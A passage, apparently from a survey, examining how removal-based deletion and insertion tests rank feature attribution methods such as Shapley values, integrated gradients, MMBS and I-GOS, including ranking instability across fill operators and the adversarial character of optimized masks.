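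The diffusion test is less favourable to Shapley values. Relevance propagation scores 0.21, between the two Shapley versions at 0.22 and 0.20. Blücher and colleagues describe the two benchmarks as consistent. They broadly are, but the claim that even badly mismatched Shapley values beat every alternative does not hold on this test. The gaps of 0.01 are about as large as the amount by which a mismatch worsens the one-sided score on average, so a shared operator could determine the order of the top methods.

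Losing their match can't be the only reason Shapley values lost their lead. The mean-colour version is mismatched in both benchmarks, yet it goes from 0.05 ahead of relevance propagation to 0.01 behind. The second benchmark changed both the score and the operator, and either change could be responsible. A difference in scale alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because plain saliency scores about 71 percent of relevance propagation's score in both benchmarks.

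All these figures come from the January 2024 preprint. Blücher and colleagues published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* the same year, and its abstract has the same main claims.

### A larger effect with single pixels

The advantage was much larger in the second crossed experiment, from Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen's *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (2026). The method it introduced, MMBS, puts the features in a random order, splits them into groups, and moves one group at a time from the reference input to its real values, multiplying slopes by the size of each move. It then averages over many random orders. MMBS lies between integrated gradients, which it matches when there is a single group, and Shapley values, which it gives when each group has one feature. The experiments on ResNet50 used eight groups and 1,024 random orders.

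Schut and colleagues computed integrated gradients and MMBS with five reference inputs and used the same five as fills in deletion tests. The fills were black, white, zero (here the average training colour), uniform noise, and a strongly blurred copy of the image. They used one photograph from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and treated every colour value of every pixel as a separate feature. Each cell gives the mean deletion score for integrated gradients, then for MMBS, and lower scores are better.

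| Reference in the method | Test: black | Test: white | Test: zero | Test: noise | Test: blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | **0.031 / 0.011** | 0.080 / 0.183 | 0.114 / 0.128 | 0.063 / 0.055 | 0.146 / 0.160 |
| White | 0.089 / 0.172 | **0.028 / 0.011** | 0.103 / 0.097 | 0.056 / 0.027 | 0.131 / 0.120 |
| Zero | 0.077 / 0.090 | 0.057 / 0.070 | **0.060 / 0.014** | 0.045 / 0.013 | 0.092 / 0.035 |
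| Noise | 0.050 / 0.046 | 0.028 / 0.020 | 0.049 / 0.018 | **0.009 / 0.005** | 0.076 / 0.037 |
| Blur | 0.057 / 0.074 | 0.043 / 0.060 | 0.068 / 0.027 | 0.039 / 0.017 | **0.071 / 0.016** |

The matched version of MMBS has the best score in all five columns. MMBS averages 0.011 over the matched cells and integrated gradients averages 0.040, where lower is better. Their averages over the 20 mismatched cells are nearly the same, at 0.072 and 0.073. When both methods use the same reference, MMBS beats integrated gradients in all five matched cells but in only 12 of the 20 mismatched ones.

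Matching improves MMBS's score by 0.061 on average and integrated gradients' score by 0.033. A likely reason is that MMBS resembles the test in more than the fill. Along its path, some groups of pixels already have their real values while others still have the reference values, as in a partly deleted image. Integrated gradients uses only blends of the whole image with the reference.

Most of the harm from mismatched operators comes from pairing black with white. A method with a black reference gives white pixels extra weight because they are furthest from black, but a test with a white fill leaves those pixels unchanged. The map therefore favors pixels whose removal has no effect in the test. This is the linear case from the previous section, with $x_i - r_i$ large in the method and zero in the test.

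A mismatch has a smaller effect when the black and white fills are excluded. Among the zero, noise and blur versions, it worsens MMBS's score by about 0.013, close to the 0.008 that Blücher and colleagues' one-sided score gives for Shapley values on patches. MMBS also clearly outperforms integrated gradients in these mismatched cases, 0.025 against 0.062. Part of its advantage therefore carries over to tests with a different but not opposite fill.

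The paper's main comparison uses a zero fill in the test and a zero reference in MMBS, integrated gradients and guided integrated gradients. On ResNet50, MMBS has the best (lowest) score, 0.014. The best existing method, guided integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image, scores 0.029. Grad-CAM scores 0.124, and a random order scores 0.160.

The crossed table gives the scores MMBS would get on this same test with other references. It would score 0.018 with noise and 0.027 with blur, still beating the existing methods. With white it would score 0.097, worse than ordinary integrated gradients, and with black it would score 0.128, worse than Grad-CAM as well. A reader who sees only the headline comparison cannot tell how much the result depends on the choice of reference.

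Schut and colleagues point out that the matched MMBS has the best score in each column, but they don't treat this as a reason to discount the comparison. They propose to check whether scores stay low under other definitions of a neutral input when the method and the test use the same definition. That would show whether MMBS can adapt to a given test. To find out whether its maps are better than those of other methods, we also need the cells in which the method and the test use different definitions.

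### Studies that vary only part of the design

An earlier paper, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), came close to a crossed design. It varied the reference in integrated gradients on Inception V4, another image classifier. The tests replaced the top-ranked pixels in 1,000 correctly classified photographs with either the mean colour or a blurred copy. References drawn from training images or uniform noise did better than most others on both tests. A blurred reference did as well as these two on the blur test, which is consistent with an advantage from matching operators, but blur is the only operator used in both the methods and the tests.

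They wondered whether the uniform-noise reference would do even better if the test also used noise, and left this for future work. Schut and colleagues' table contains an answer for a different network. Integrated gradients with a noise reference does well on most of the five tests, but its lead is by far the largest on the noise test, where it scores 0.009 and the next-best reference scores 0.039. On the zero test it leads by only 0.011. So noise is a good reference in general, and it does even better when the test also uses noise.

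*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* also includes a test that removes a box around each map's centre of mass, rather than removing pixels in ranked order. All the references did about equally well on this test, and only slightly better than a random map. Objects usually sit near the middle of a photograph, so even a random map puts the box in roughly the right place. A matched fill can gain little advantage on such a coarse test, but the test can't distinguish good maps from bad ones either.

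There is less evidence for tabular data. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) compared six kinds of reference in four attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of SHAP, on five datasets. The test replaced the top-ranked features with random noise and measured the fall in F1, a measure of classification accuracy that allows for unequal class sizes. Uniform noise and maximum-distance references, which lie as far as possible from the input, often did no better than a random ranking. Training-data averages, constants, blur and Gaussian noise centred on the input did better.

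Because every test used the same operator, these results can't show whether a reference did well because it was better in general or because it matched the test. Gaussian noise might have done well because the test also used noise, but then we might expect uniform noise to have done better than it did. Haug and colleagues suggest instead that references work better the closer they are to the distribution of the data.

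Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022) raised this objection in *BASED-XAI* and tried to remove the confound by varying both the attribution reference and the test operator. (They say the earlier test used Gaussian blur, whereas Haug and colleagues report random noise, but the objection to using a single operator holds either way.) They combined four references with three test operators across three attribution methods and five datasets. The references were the median of each feature, a sample of training data, the nearest neighbours of the input, and training examples of the opposite class. The tests replaced features with the median, with values drawn from the training data, or with values as far away as possible.

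Only the median appears on both sides, so one of the 12 combinations is matched, and the published averages pool it with the others. They measure the area between the curve for a random ranking and the curve for the attribution method, where larger is better:

| Reference in the method | Separate ranking for each input | One ranking for the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite class | 0.229 | 0.112 |
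| Training data | 0.195 | 0.111 |
| Median | 0.081 | 0.109 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.037 | 0.087 |

The median ranks third of four even though one in three of its tests used its own operator. Any gain from this match was too small to make up for the median's weakness as a reference. The median test could still favor maps made with the median, but checking this would require that test's separate scores.

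Hameed and colleagues also used a check that doesn't depend on the test's operator. They added four columns of random numbers to each dataset before training and looked at how high the attribution methods ranked them. On a spam-detection dataset, the median and nearest-neighbour references ranked a random column higher than the other two references did. This suggests that the median's low average is partly due to poor rankings, not only to an unfavourable choice of tests.

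### When the method and the test share more than a fill

A method and a test can also share a correction for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning altered images unlike the model's training data. In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021), Qiu, Yang and colleagues modified both RISE and the deletion test in this way, producing RISE+ and Deletion+. On ResNet50, RISE+ improved on RISE by 14 percent on the ordinary deletion test and by 25 percent on Deletion+. On VGG16, an older image classifier, the gains were 7 and 16 percent.

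The percentages make the extra gain on Deletion+ look larger than it is. On ResNet50, the ordinary deletion score fell by 0.057 (from 0.411 to 0.354) and the Deletion+ score fell by 0.064 (from 0.256 to 0.192). The two drops are almost the same size, but the second is a larger percentage because it starts from a lower score. The difference is clearer on VGG16, where the scores fell by 0.026 on ordinary deletion and 0.041 on Deletion+. The same paper reports that its modified version of occlusion shows its advantage mainly on Deletion+. This is consistent with a benefit from using the same correction in both the map and the test, though RISE+ also did better on ordinary deletion, which lacks the correction.

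LIME's whole procedure resembles a removal test. According to *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (Manna and Sett, 2024), Li, Du and colleagues acknowledge its similarity to tests that remove features in ranked order in *M4*, a benchmark of attribution methods across several kinds of data and models. LIME's scores on such tests may therefore be skewed. The remark does not quantify this possible bias, and neither of the two large crossed experiments includes LIME. One could measure it by running LIME with several fills on each of several tests, as Blücher and colleagues did with Shapley values. This would only isolate the effect of the shared fill, because every version of LIME would still hide parts of the input.

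## Do rankings change when only the test's removal operator changes?

The rankings often change. To check, an experimenter can compute each attribution map once, keep the model and inputs fixed, and repeat the removal test with a different fill. On a movie-review classifier, Ju and colleagues could make any of three methods rank first by changing only the fill. Two larger experiments on images show how common such changes are and suggest that using the same removal operator in the method and the test is only one of the causes.

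### Forty versions of one test

Blücher and colleagues built 40 versions of the removal test by combining five fills, four patch counts (25, 100, 500 and 5,000 per image) and two ResNet50 networks that differ only in their training. The fills were the four from their Shapley experiment and a diffusion model. They used each version to rank saliency, integrated gradients, gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and a random order on 100 random ImageNet photographs. They also ranked saliency and integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image.

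Most-influential-first removal produced 17 different rankings, and least-influential-first removal produced 23. Someone who wanted to promote a method could search the 40 versions for one that flatters it, as Blücher and colleagues point out. The counts exaggerate the effect of the fill, because the versions also differ in patch size and network, and because a swap between the two worst methods counts as a new ranking. But the changes also reach the top places, as in this example with three of the methods and two of the fills:

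| Place | Training patch, most influential first | Training patch, least influential first | Diffusion, most influential first | Diffusion, least influential first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated gradients | Relevance propagation | Relevance propagation | Integrated gradients |
| 2 | Relevance propagation | Saliency | Saliency | Relevance propagation |
| 3 | Saliency | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients | Saliency |

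Relevance propagation beats saliency in all four columns. Only integrated gradients moves, and it is always either first or last.

A matching effect alone cannot explain this result. Integrated gradients used a zero reference, which for these networks probably means the average colour. In a linear model, this is roughly equivalent to the training-patch fill, so integrated gradients would give the best order on that test whether the most or least influential patches were removed first. But here it comes last when the least influential patches are removed first.

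### The random-order score as a measure of reliability

Blücher and colleagues examined how the fill itself affects the network's output. Suppose we cover a few random patches of a duck photograph. If the probability of "duck" drops sharply, the fill has probably disrupted the network, because most of the duck is still visible. If the probability falls slowly, the network can still use what remains. The random-order score measures this without using an attribution method, and Blücher and colleagues treat a high score as a sign that the network's outputs on the altered images are reliable.

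Diffusion fills had the highest random-order scores on both networks. Training patches scored low, and the mean-colour fill's score depended on the network. The standard ResNet50's confidence in the original class fell quickly, but the other network, whose training included heavy image augmentation, stayed confident even when flat patches covered much of the image. Simple fills were more reliable with large patches, and inpainting with small ones.

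An operator that removed nothing would get the best score on this measure, so diffusion might score well partly because it paints evidence back in, such as the snow behind the husky. A vision transformer can drop patches without filling them, so no evidence can return. On such a model, dropping patches gave nearly the same random-order score as diffusion, which suggests that restored evidence doesn't fully explain diffusion's score.

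Blücher and colleagues then asked which properties of a test predict its ranking. For each of the 40 versions, they measured agreement with the most common ranking, giving more weight to the top places, and correlated this agreement with several properties:

| Property of the test | Most influential first | Least influential first |
|---|---|---|
| Random-order score | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Network's confidence in any class | 0.59 | 0.11 |
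| Number of patches | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Fill | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Network | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Chance (standard deviation) | 0.16 | 0.16 |

For most-influential-first removal, the random-order score is clearly the best predictor of agreement, and the versions with high scores all agree. For least-influential-first removal, the number of patches is a slightly better predictor. The correlations for the fill are somewhat inflated, because fills have no natural order and Blücher and colleagues reported the best of all possible orderings. Confidence in any class predicts agreement less well than the random-order score because a fill can make the network confident in the wrong class. For example, a training patch that shows a dog raises the probability of "dog".

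Agreement with the most common ranking doesn't make a ranking correct, since a different selection of 40 tests could have produced a different most common ranking. But the random-order score should still matter, because it limits how much a method can improve on random removal. A deletion score can't go below zero, so if random removal gives 0.1, a perfect ranking can improve on it by at most 0.1. The scores of all useful methods then fall within that narrow range, where small effects can decide their order. Least-influential-first removal has the opposite problem. Its score can't exceed 1, so a random-order score of 0.9 would leave little room for improvement. The data fit this explanation well. The average gap between the methods' curves correlates with the random-order score at 0.88 for most-influential-first removal and at −0.92 for least-influential-first removal.

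This also helps explain the integrated gradients example. The two tests with the most room, diffusion with the most influential patches removed first and training patches with the least influential removed first, both rank relevance propagation first and integrated gradients last. The other two tests both rank integrated gradients first. With only three methods, this agreement may be a coincidence, caused by a lack of room shuffling the rankings at random. It could also mean that some systematic effect favours integrated gradients when there is little room.

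### Eleven operators and the stability of insertion

Picard and colleagues used more methods and a different set of fills. They tested over 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 with more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and compared deletion and insertion rankings across 11 operators on about 14,000 explanations. The operators were:

- constants: zero, the dataset mean, the dataset median, the average colour of the image, or a random colour
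- noise, either uniform or Gaussian
- pixels shuffled across the whole image or within a small area
- a scrambled magnitude or a scrambled phase in the image's frequency spectrum.

The deletion ranking changed so much from one operator to the next that Picard and colleagues consider the metric unreliable for comparing methods. Their propositions about linear models only partly explain this, because the second concerns noise added to the pixels, while the experiment replaces the pixels with noise. For a linear model, replacing pixels with noise has the same expected effect as filling them with the noise's average value. The two noise operators therefore don't favour the plain gradient the way added noise can, so much of the instability probably comes from how the network responds to the altered images.

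The insertion ranking was much steadier. Picard and colleagues argue that this stability is misleading, because an insertion test starts from an image made entirely of fill. They measured how unusual each altered image was by the distance between the network's internal representation of it and that of the nearest training image. Insertion accumulated 80 percent of its score on out-of-distribution inputs, while deletion reached that level on inputs that were mostly in distribution. (They seem to have chosen 80 percent as a level for marking the curves, so the finding is about which steps it takes to reach that level.) In their view, insertion mainly rewards methods that bring the image back into distribution in as few steps as possible, and this hardly depends on the fill.

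Picard and colleagues also gave the ResNet50 images made only of fill, and it confidently predicted a class for most of the operators they tried.

The two experiments seem to contradict each other, but their choice of fills could explain the difference. With a fixed operator, insertion and least-influential-first removal give the same area, so their results can be compared. Blücher and colleagues found more rankings in that direction than in the other (23 against 17), while Picard and colleagues found fewer changes. Picard and colleagues say that the earlier experiment lacked fills that remove a lot of information. Such fills should lower the random-order score, which leaves more room for insertion and less for deletion. Blücher and colleagues also found that the top places in the rankings under least-influential-first removal agreed most when the random-order score was low.

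If this is right, insertion is steadier only with fills that quickly destroy the prediction. The repeat on a vision transformer, with nine operators and 6,000 explanations, is consistent with this. Deletion was as unreliable as before, but insertion depended on the operator more than it had on the ResNet50. Picard and colleagues suspect that the transformer's architecture and training augmentation caused this. Both could make a model better at recognising a partly filled image, which would leave less room for insertion to raise the prediction.

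### Rank changes without a match

A match between the removal operators used for attribution and testing can't directly favour a method that has no removal operator. Such methods still change rank when the test's operator changes. The clearest case is the random order, which is generated without using the model. Blücher and colleagues found that it beat established attribution methods in both removal directions in the tests with the lowest random-order scores, but ranked towards the bottom in the more reliable tests.

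Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, also found that early in the test on VGG-16, masking random pixels lowered the output faster than masking the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. This happened with both a zero fill and a noise fill, so a tester who tried only these two would see a consistent result and might trust it.

They think this happened because scattered pixels disturb the network more than a solid block does. The three methods that did best, the plain gradient and two variants of backpropagation, all select isolated pixels, as random masking does, while Grad-CAM selects a connected region. To separate the effect of scatter from that of location, Wang and Wang took the 15,000 to 30,000 pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest and masked random subsets of them. Masking these subsets lowered the output faster than masking the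 same number of Grad-CAM's top pixels or of pixels drawn from the whole image. So the location of the masked pixels matters, as an attribution test assumes, but their scatter matters too, and a method can score better because of it without identifying the evidence any better.

Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) report a similar pattern in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*. On three convolutional networks, tests that deleted pixels, blurred them or replaced them with the mean colour all ranked SmoothGrad first. In their own test, in which a diffusion model repaints the top-ranked patches, the top method was Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method. None of these three methods removes parts of the image to produce its maps. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad's scattered maps make the simpler tests produce out-of-distribution images. But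 their test differs in more than the operator. It prompts the diffusion model with the name of the class the network ranks second, and it counts a success only if the prediction changes to that class. Either difference might explain why SmoothGrad no longer ranked first.

The comparison among the three simple operators is cleaner. Cohen and colleagues rescaled the scores for each test and measured the average distance between the attribution methods and a random map:

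| Operator | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Mean colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |

When the test replaces pixels with the mean colour, it hardly separates attribution methods from random maps on AlexNet but separates them well on the transformer. Deleting pixels instead separates them better on AlexNet and much worse on the transformer. This supports the view that no operator is reliable for every model.

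### A case where the order holds

Changing the operator doesn't always change the ranking. Møller and colleagues scored three methods on ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, using the insertion score minus the deletion score. They repeated the test with three fills:

| Method | Noise | Zero | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

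The order is the same in every column, and Møller and colleagues conclude that the ranking appears stable even though the scores are sensitive to the fill. But RISE leads integrated gradients by 0.128 with noise and by only 0.038 with blur, so a fourth method could easily fall between them on one test and outside them on another. The top method, Ra-NEM, is a neural network that Møller and colleagues trained to produce rankings that score well on such tests. Its training used all three fills, so it has a matched operator in every column, and the table can't show how it would perform on a fill not used in training.

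### Instability from other sources

Rankings can also be unstable when the operator stays the same. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested whether attribution methods rank similarly from one image to the next. They borrowed techniques from psychology for checking whether different raters give the same people similar scores, treating each image as a rater and each attribution method as the thing being rated.

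They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than expected by chance. Suppose a test ranks method A above method B on 60 of 100 images. A has the better average rank, but alpha is only about 0.04, so the result is little help in deciding which map to trust for the next image. If A ranks higher on 90 images, alpha is about 0.64.

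Tomsett and colleagues applied this to a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. They compared four attribution methods and an edge detector, which ignores the network, and replaced pixels with either the dataset mean or random colours. They found that details of the test such as this choice can significantly affect the scores, that the rankings can be unreliable for individual images, and that different tests don't measure the same underlying quality. These findings are a reason for caution about the 40 rankings too. Each ranking is an average over 100 photographs, and methods with similar scores might change places if another 100 were used.

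Rankings also depend on the model and the dataset. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced Meta-Rank, a benchmark that tests eight attribution methods on six convolutional networks and four image datasets in both removal directions. They compared rankings by Spearman correlation and counted anything above 0.8 as strong. This is fairly strict for eight methods, because swapping only the first and fourth would lower the correlation from 1 to 0.79.

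| What changed | Comparisons with strong correlation |
|---|---|
| Network | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Removal direction | 0 of 9 |

The rankings were stable only across training stages of the same network. Changing the network or the dataset is different from changing the operator, because an attribution method may really work better on one network than on another. A disagreement between removal directions is harder to justify, since the model, the images and the maps are the same. However, interactions between features can cause this disagreement even with a perfectly reliable operator.

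Duan and colleagues also replaced their usual fill with one that estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. The rankings still didn't correlate strongly across four combinations of network, dataset and direction. This comparison doesn't show how much each ranking moved when only the fill changed, which would require correlating the rankings from the two fills within the same setting.

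Meta-Rank's overall leaderboard may reflect a match between the attribution methods' removal operator and the test's. Gradient times input comes first, followed by integrated gradients and DeepLift, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input. All three normally measure contributions from a zero reference. If the benchmark's usual fill is also zero, these methods share its operator. Duan and colleagues instead attribute the ranking to multiplication by the input, which they say makes the maps more stable. In the main benchmark by Blücher and colleagues, gradient times input scored only 0.05, against 0.35 for relevance propagation. That benchmark averaged the attributions within each of 25 large patches, so positive and negative values could cancel. Taking absolute values before averaging raised the method's score to 0.19.

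### Time series

For time series, the effect of a fill can depend on the class. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) suggests that a classifier's biases towards certain classes may influence removal tests. Suppose a classifier separates recordings that contain a spike from flat ones. Replacing values with zeros quickly destroys the evidence for a spike, but a flat recording stays flat whichever values are replaced, so every attribution method would look useless on the flat recordings. A follow-up, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), investigates such effects on synthetic data, using zeros and Gaussian noise as fills.

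*Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) describes a test that changes only the removal operator. Its classifier represents each stretch of a recording by a set of weights over learned concepts, and the weights sum to one. The test ranks the stretches once per method, then replaces the weights of the top-ranked ones with zeros, with equal weights for all concepts, or with the average weights from the training data. All-zero weights can't occur in normal use, but the other two fills are valid inputs in the sense that their weights still sum to one. If a method beat the others only with the zero fill, its advantage would depend on inputs the classifier never normally receives.

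## What does a mask optimized against the deletion score find?

Most of the attribution methods in the previous sections follow a fixed procedure, and the removal test is applied to the result afterwards. Another approach is to search directly for the removal that lowers the output most and use the result as the explanation. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) does this for images. The method optimizes nearly the same quantity that the deletion test measures, so it should score well. But a good score doesn't show that the mask covers the evidence the model used, because a mask can also lower the output by creating a pattern that causes an error in the model.

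### The smallest mask that destroys the prediction

A mask $m$ gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the pixel, 0 removes it, and anything in between blends it with the fill $r$:

$$\Pi(x, m)_i = m_i x_i + (1 - m_i) r_i.$$

Fong and Vedaldi tried three removal operators. The fill was an average colour, random noise, or a blurred version of the image, with stronger blur where the mask removes more. They then searched for

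$$m^* = \arg\min_{m} \; f(\Pi(x, m)) + \lambda \sum_i (1 - m_i),$$

where $f$ is the probability of the class under study. The first term is small when masking destroys the prediction. The second charges $\lambda$ for every removed pixel, because otherwise the search could simply remove the whole image. Fong and Vedaldi call this the deletion game. In their preservation game, the search looks for the smallest part of the image that is enough to keep the prediction.

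They solve both games by gradient descent. The computer works out how a small change in each mask value would affect the objective, adjusts all the values a little, and repeats this 300 times. The pixels with the lowest final values count as the most important.

This objective differs slightly from the deletion score. It evaluates a single masked image instead of a sequence of removals, and the deletion test completely removes pixels that the mask may have dimmed only slightly. But if the ranking starts with a small region whose removal destroys the prediction, the deletion curve should still drop early.

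### The resemblance to an adversarial attack

An adversarial example is an image with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a classifier misread it, often without any difference that a person would notice. To find one, an attacker can minimise

$$f(x + \delta) + \mu \lVert \delta \rVert^2$$

over possible changes $\delta$. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) compares this search with mask optimization. (Its printed formula has a minus sign before the second term, which would reward large changes.) The two are very similar, because masking also adds a change to the image, namely $\delta_i = (1 - m_i)(r_i - x_i)$. A mask can only move pixels towards the fill, but a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 mask values to adjust, which leaves a lot of freedom.

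The penalty for removed pixels doesn't guide the search towards the object either. If $\lambda$ is 0.0001, removing a 50 × 50 patch that covers the object adds a penalty of 0.25. A faint pattern that dims the whole image by 1 percent on average adds only 0.05. If both destroy the prediction, the faint pattern has the better objective value.

*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) shows a mask of this kind. They multiplied a photograph by the mask, which is the same as a zero fill. The masked photograph looks almost unchanged to a person, but the classifier, which had recognised a "tabby cat" with high confidence, no longer does. The mask doesn't hide the cat, so it can't show which parts of the cat the classifier relied on.

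Fong and Vedaldi's failure cases are easier to see. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, correctly recognised a photograph that included a pole against the sky. With a constant fill, the search left the pole in place but produced sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky, and GoogLeNet no longer recognised the image. In another example, a search that applied the constant, noise and blur fills together produced a mask with swirls along the rim of a cup.

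They found that constant and noise fills produce such artifacts more easily than blur, because they allow sharp colour contrasts. The formula for $\delta_i$ shows why. In a clear sky, a blurred copy is almost identical to the original, so $r_i - x_i$ is close to zero and the mask can barely change the pixels. A grey or noisy fill differs from the sky almost everywhere, so the mask can change them much more.

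### How the countermeasures work

Blur is therefore one countermeasure, and Fong and Vedaldi combine it with three others.

They use a coarse mask with 28 × 28 values, enlarge it eightfold in each dimension to cover the image, and smooth it. Each value then controls a block of pixels, which makes fine patterns hard to form, and the search can adjust only 784 values instead of 50,176.

They also penalise abrupt changes in the mask by adding the cubed differences between neighbouring mask values to the objective. A jump from 0 to 1 between two neighbours adds 1 to this sum, while the same change in ten steps of 0.1 adds only 0.01, so soft edges are penalised much less than sharp ones. A jump of 0.02 adds just 0.000008, so the penalty does little against a faint pattern like the one on the tabby cat, which the coarse mask has to prevent. The penalty can also fail to prevent sharp edges. The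 settings listed for the sky example include its usual weight, which was apparently not enough with a constant fill.

Their last countermeasure is to shift the mask randomly by up to three pixels relative to the image at each step, and to minimise the average output over these shifts. An artifact that depends on exact alignment with the pixels no longer works once the mask moves, but a mask over a dog's face still covers most of it.

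Dabkowski and Gal make the fill unpredictable instead. They use a blurred copy of the image half the time and a random colour with added noise otherwise, so the masks cannot be fitted to a single operator. They also train a neural network on 250,000 images to produce masks, rather than searching separately for each image. The network could in theory still learn to produce adversarial masks, but they consider this difficult in practice.

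Extremal Perturbation, a 2019 successor to Fong and Vedaldi's method, fixes the mask's area as a percentage of the image, so nobody has to choose $\lambda$ (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022, *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*). The area limit alone would still allow small, sharp artifacts in the sky, but the method also restricts the search to very smooth masks.

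Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, object that these defences need tuning by hand and blur out fine detail. Their method, FGVis, adjusts every pixel separately and, during the search, blocks any gradient that would push a neuron beyond its activation on the original image. If neurons detect features such as edges, the masked image should then contain only features that the original has in the same place.

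To test this, they started from an empty image and searched for a mask that would make the classifier predict a class absent from the photograph, such as a limousine in a photograph of a lizard. Without the filter, the search succeeded on all 1,000 photographs for each of four networks. With the filter, it succeeded on 0.2 percent of them for one network and on none for the others. This is strong evidence that unrestricted masks can create almost any prediction and that the filter prevents this.

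However, a deletion mask only has to weaken the evidence for the current class, not create evidence for another, and the filter lets activations fall freely. The filter should block new edges in the sky, but it may allow a scattered pattern of tiny removals that disrupts features already in the image, and the limousine test can't detect this.

### I-GOS and iGOS++

*Saliency As A Schedule Intuitive Image Attribution* lists I-GOS and iGOS++ among the methods that followed Fong and Vedaldi's. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2019) introduced I-GOS because Fong and Vedaldi's search is slow and can get stuck on poor masks. At each step, I-GOS updates the mask using the average of the gradients along a path from the current mask to the fully removed image, as in integrated gradients. It keeps the penalty on abrupt changes, uses a strongly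 blurred copy of the image as the fill, and adds different random noise to the image at each point on the path.

Qi and colleagues evaluated the masks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The deletion and insertion tests used the same strongly blurred fill as the optimization. Each cell below gives the deletion score (lower is better), then the insertion score (higher is better), on ResNet50:

| Mask resolution | Fong and Vedaldi's mask | I-GOS | Other methods |
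|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 0.047 / 0.496 | 0.042 / 0.585 | RISE 0.120 / 0.564; integrated gradients 0.091 / 0.292 |
| 112 × 112 | 0.075 / 0.509 | 0.070 / 0.594 | – |
| 28 × 28 | 0.115 / 0.556 | 0.106 / 0.599 | – |
| 14 × 14 | 0.156 / 0.596 | 0.139 / 0.639 | – |
| 7 × 7 | 0.226 / 0.600 | 0.161 / 0.663 | Grad-CAM 0.168 / 0.652 |

At full resolution, the optimized masks from I-GOS and from Fong and Vedaldi both have much lower deletion scores than RISE. On insertion, RISE beats Fong and Vedaldi's mask and is only 0.021 behind I-GOS. That gap is small enough that it could come from I-GOS using the same blur as the test, while RISE fills removed pixels with zeros.

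Finer masks do better on deletion and worse on insertion. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, a retrospective from the group that developed both I-GOS and iGOS++, warns that adversarial masks are a greater danger at high resolution because the optimizer has more values to adjust. The table is consistent with this warning but is weak evidence for it, because the tests remove or restore pixels at the mask's own resolution and, as Qi and colleagues point out, restoring larger blocks gives the network more context at each step.

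A better comparison keeps the resolution fixed and turns off one countermeasure at a time. Qi and colleagues did this on VGG19:

| Version of I-GOS | 224 × 224 | 28 × 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.034 / 0.525 | 0.090 / 0.570 |
| No penalty on abrupt changes | 0.031 / 0.371 | 0.084 / 0.518 |
| No added noise | 0.056 / 0.419 | 0.087 / 0.563 |

Without the penalty, the deletion score improves slightly, but the insertion score drops by 0.153 at full resolution and by 0.052 at 28 × 28. Someone who chose between the two versions by deletion score alone would pick the one with the more adversarial masks. The difference between the two insertion drops supports the warning about resolution much better than the first table does.

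Removing the noise at full resolution makes both scores worse. If the noise only suppressed adversarial masks, we might expect removing it to improve the deletion score, as removing the penalty does. So the noise probably also helps the search find better masks in general.

Qi and colleagues use the insertion score to detect adversarial masks. An artifact in the sky can destroy a prediction, but restoring only that part of the sky to an emptied image shouldn't bring the prediction back. In one failure case, the insertion curve stayed flat until almost every pixel had been restored. Qi and colleagues say I-GOS usually works poorly when the network is wrong or its confidence is below 0.01.

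However, a low insertion score doesn't always mean that the mask is in the wrong place. On a photograph of a daddy longlegs, I-GOS without noise may have lowered the network's confidence just by putting a gap in each leg. The mask covers too little of the legs for the network to recognise the animal from the covered parts alone. The retrospective calls masks like this adversarial too, although they cover real evidence, unlike a pattern in the sky.

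*iGOS++* (2020) addresses the problem by adding the insertion goal to the objective, so the highlighted region must also be enough for the prediction. The insertion score rises from 0.66 to 0.73 at 7 × 7, and from 0.59 to 0.72 at both 28 × 28 and 224 × 224. It also changes the penalty to

$$\sum_u e^{-(\nabla x_u)^2 / \sigma^2} \, \lVert \nabla m_u \rVert_\beta^\beta,$$

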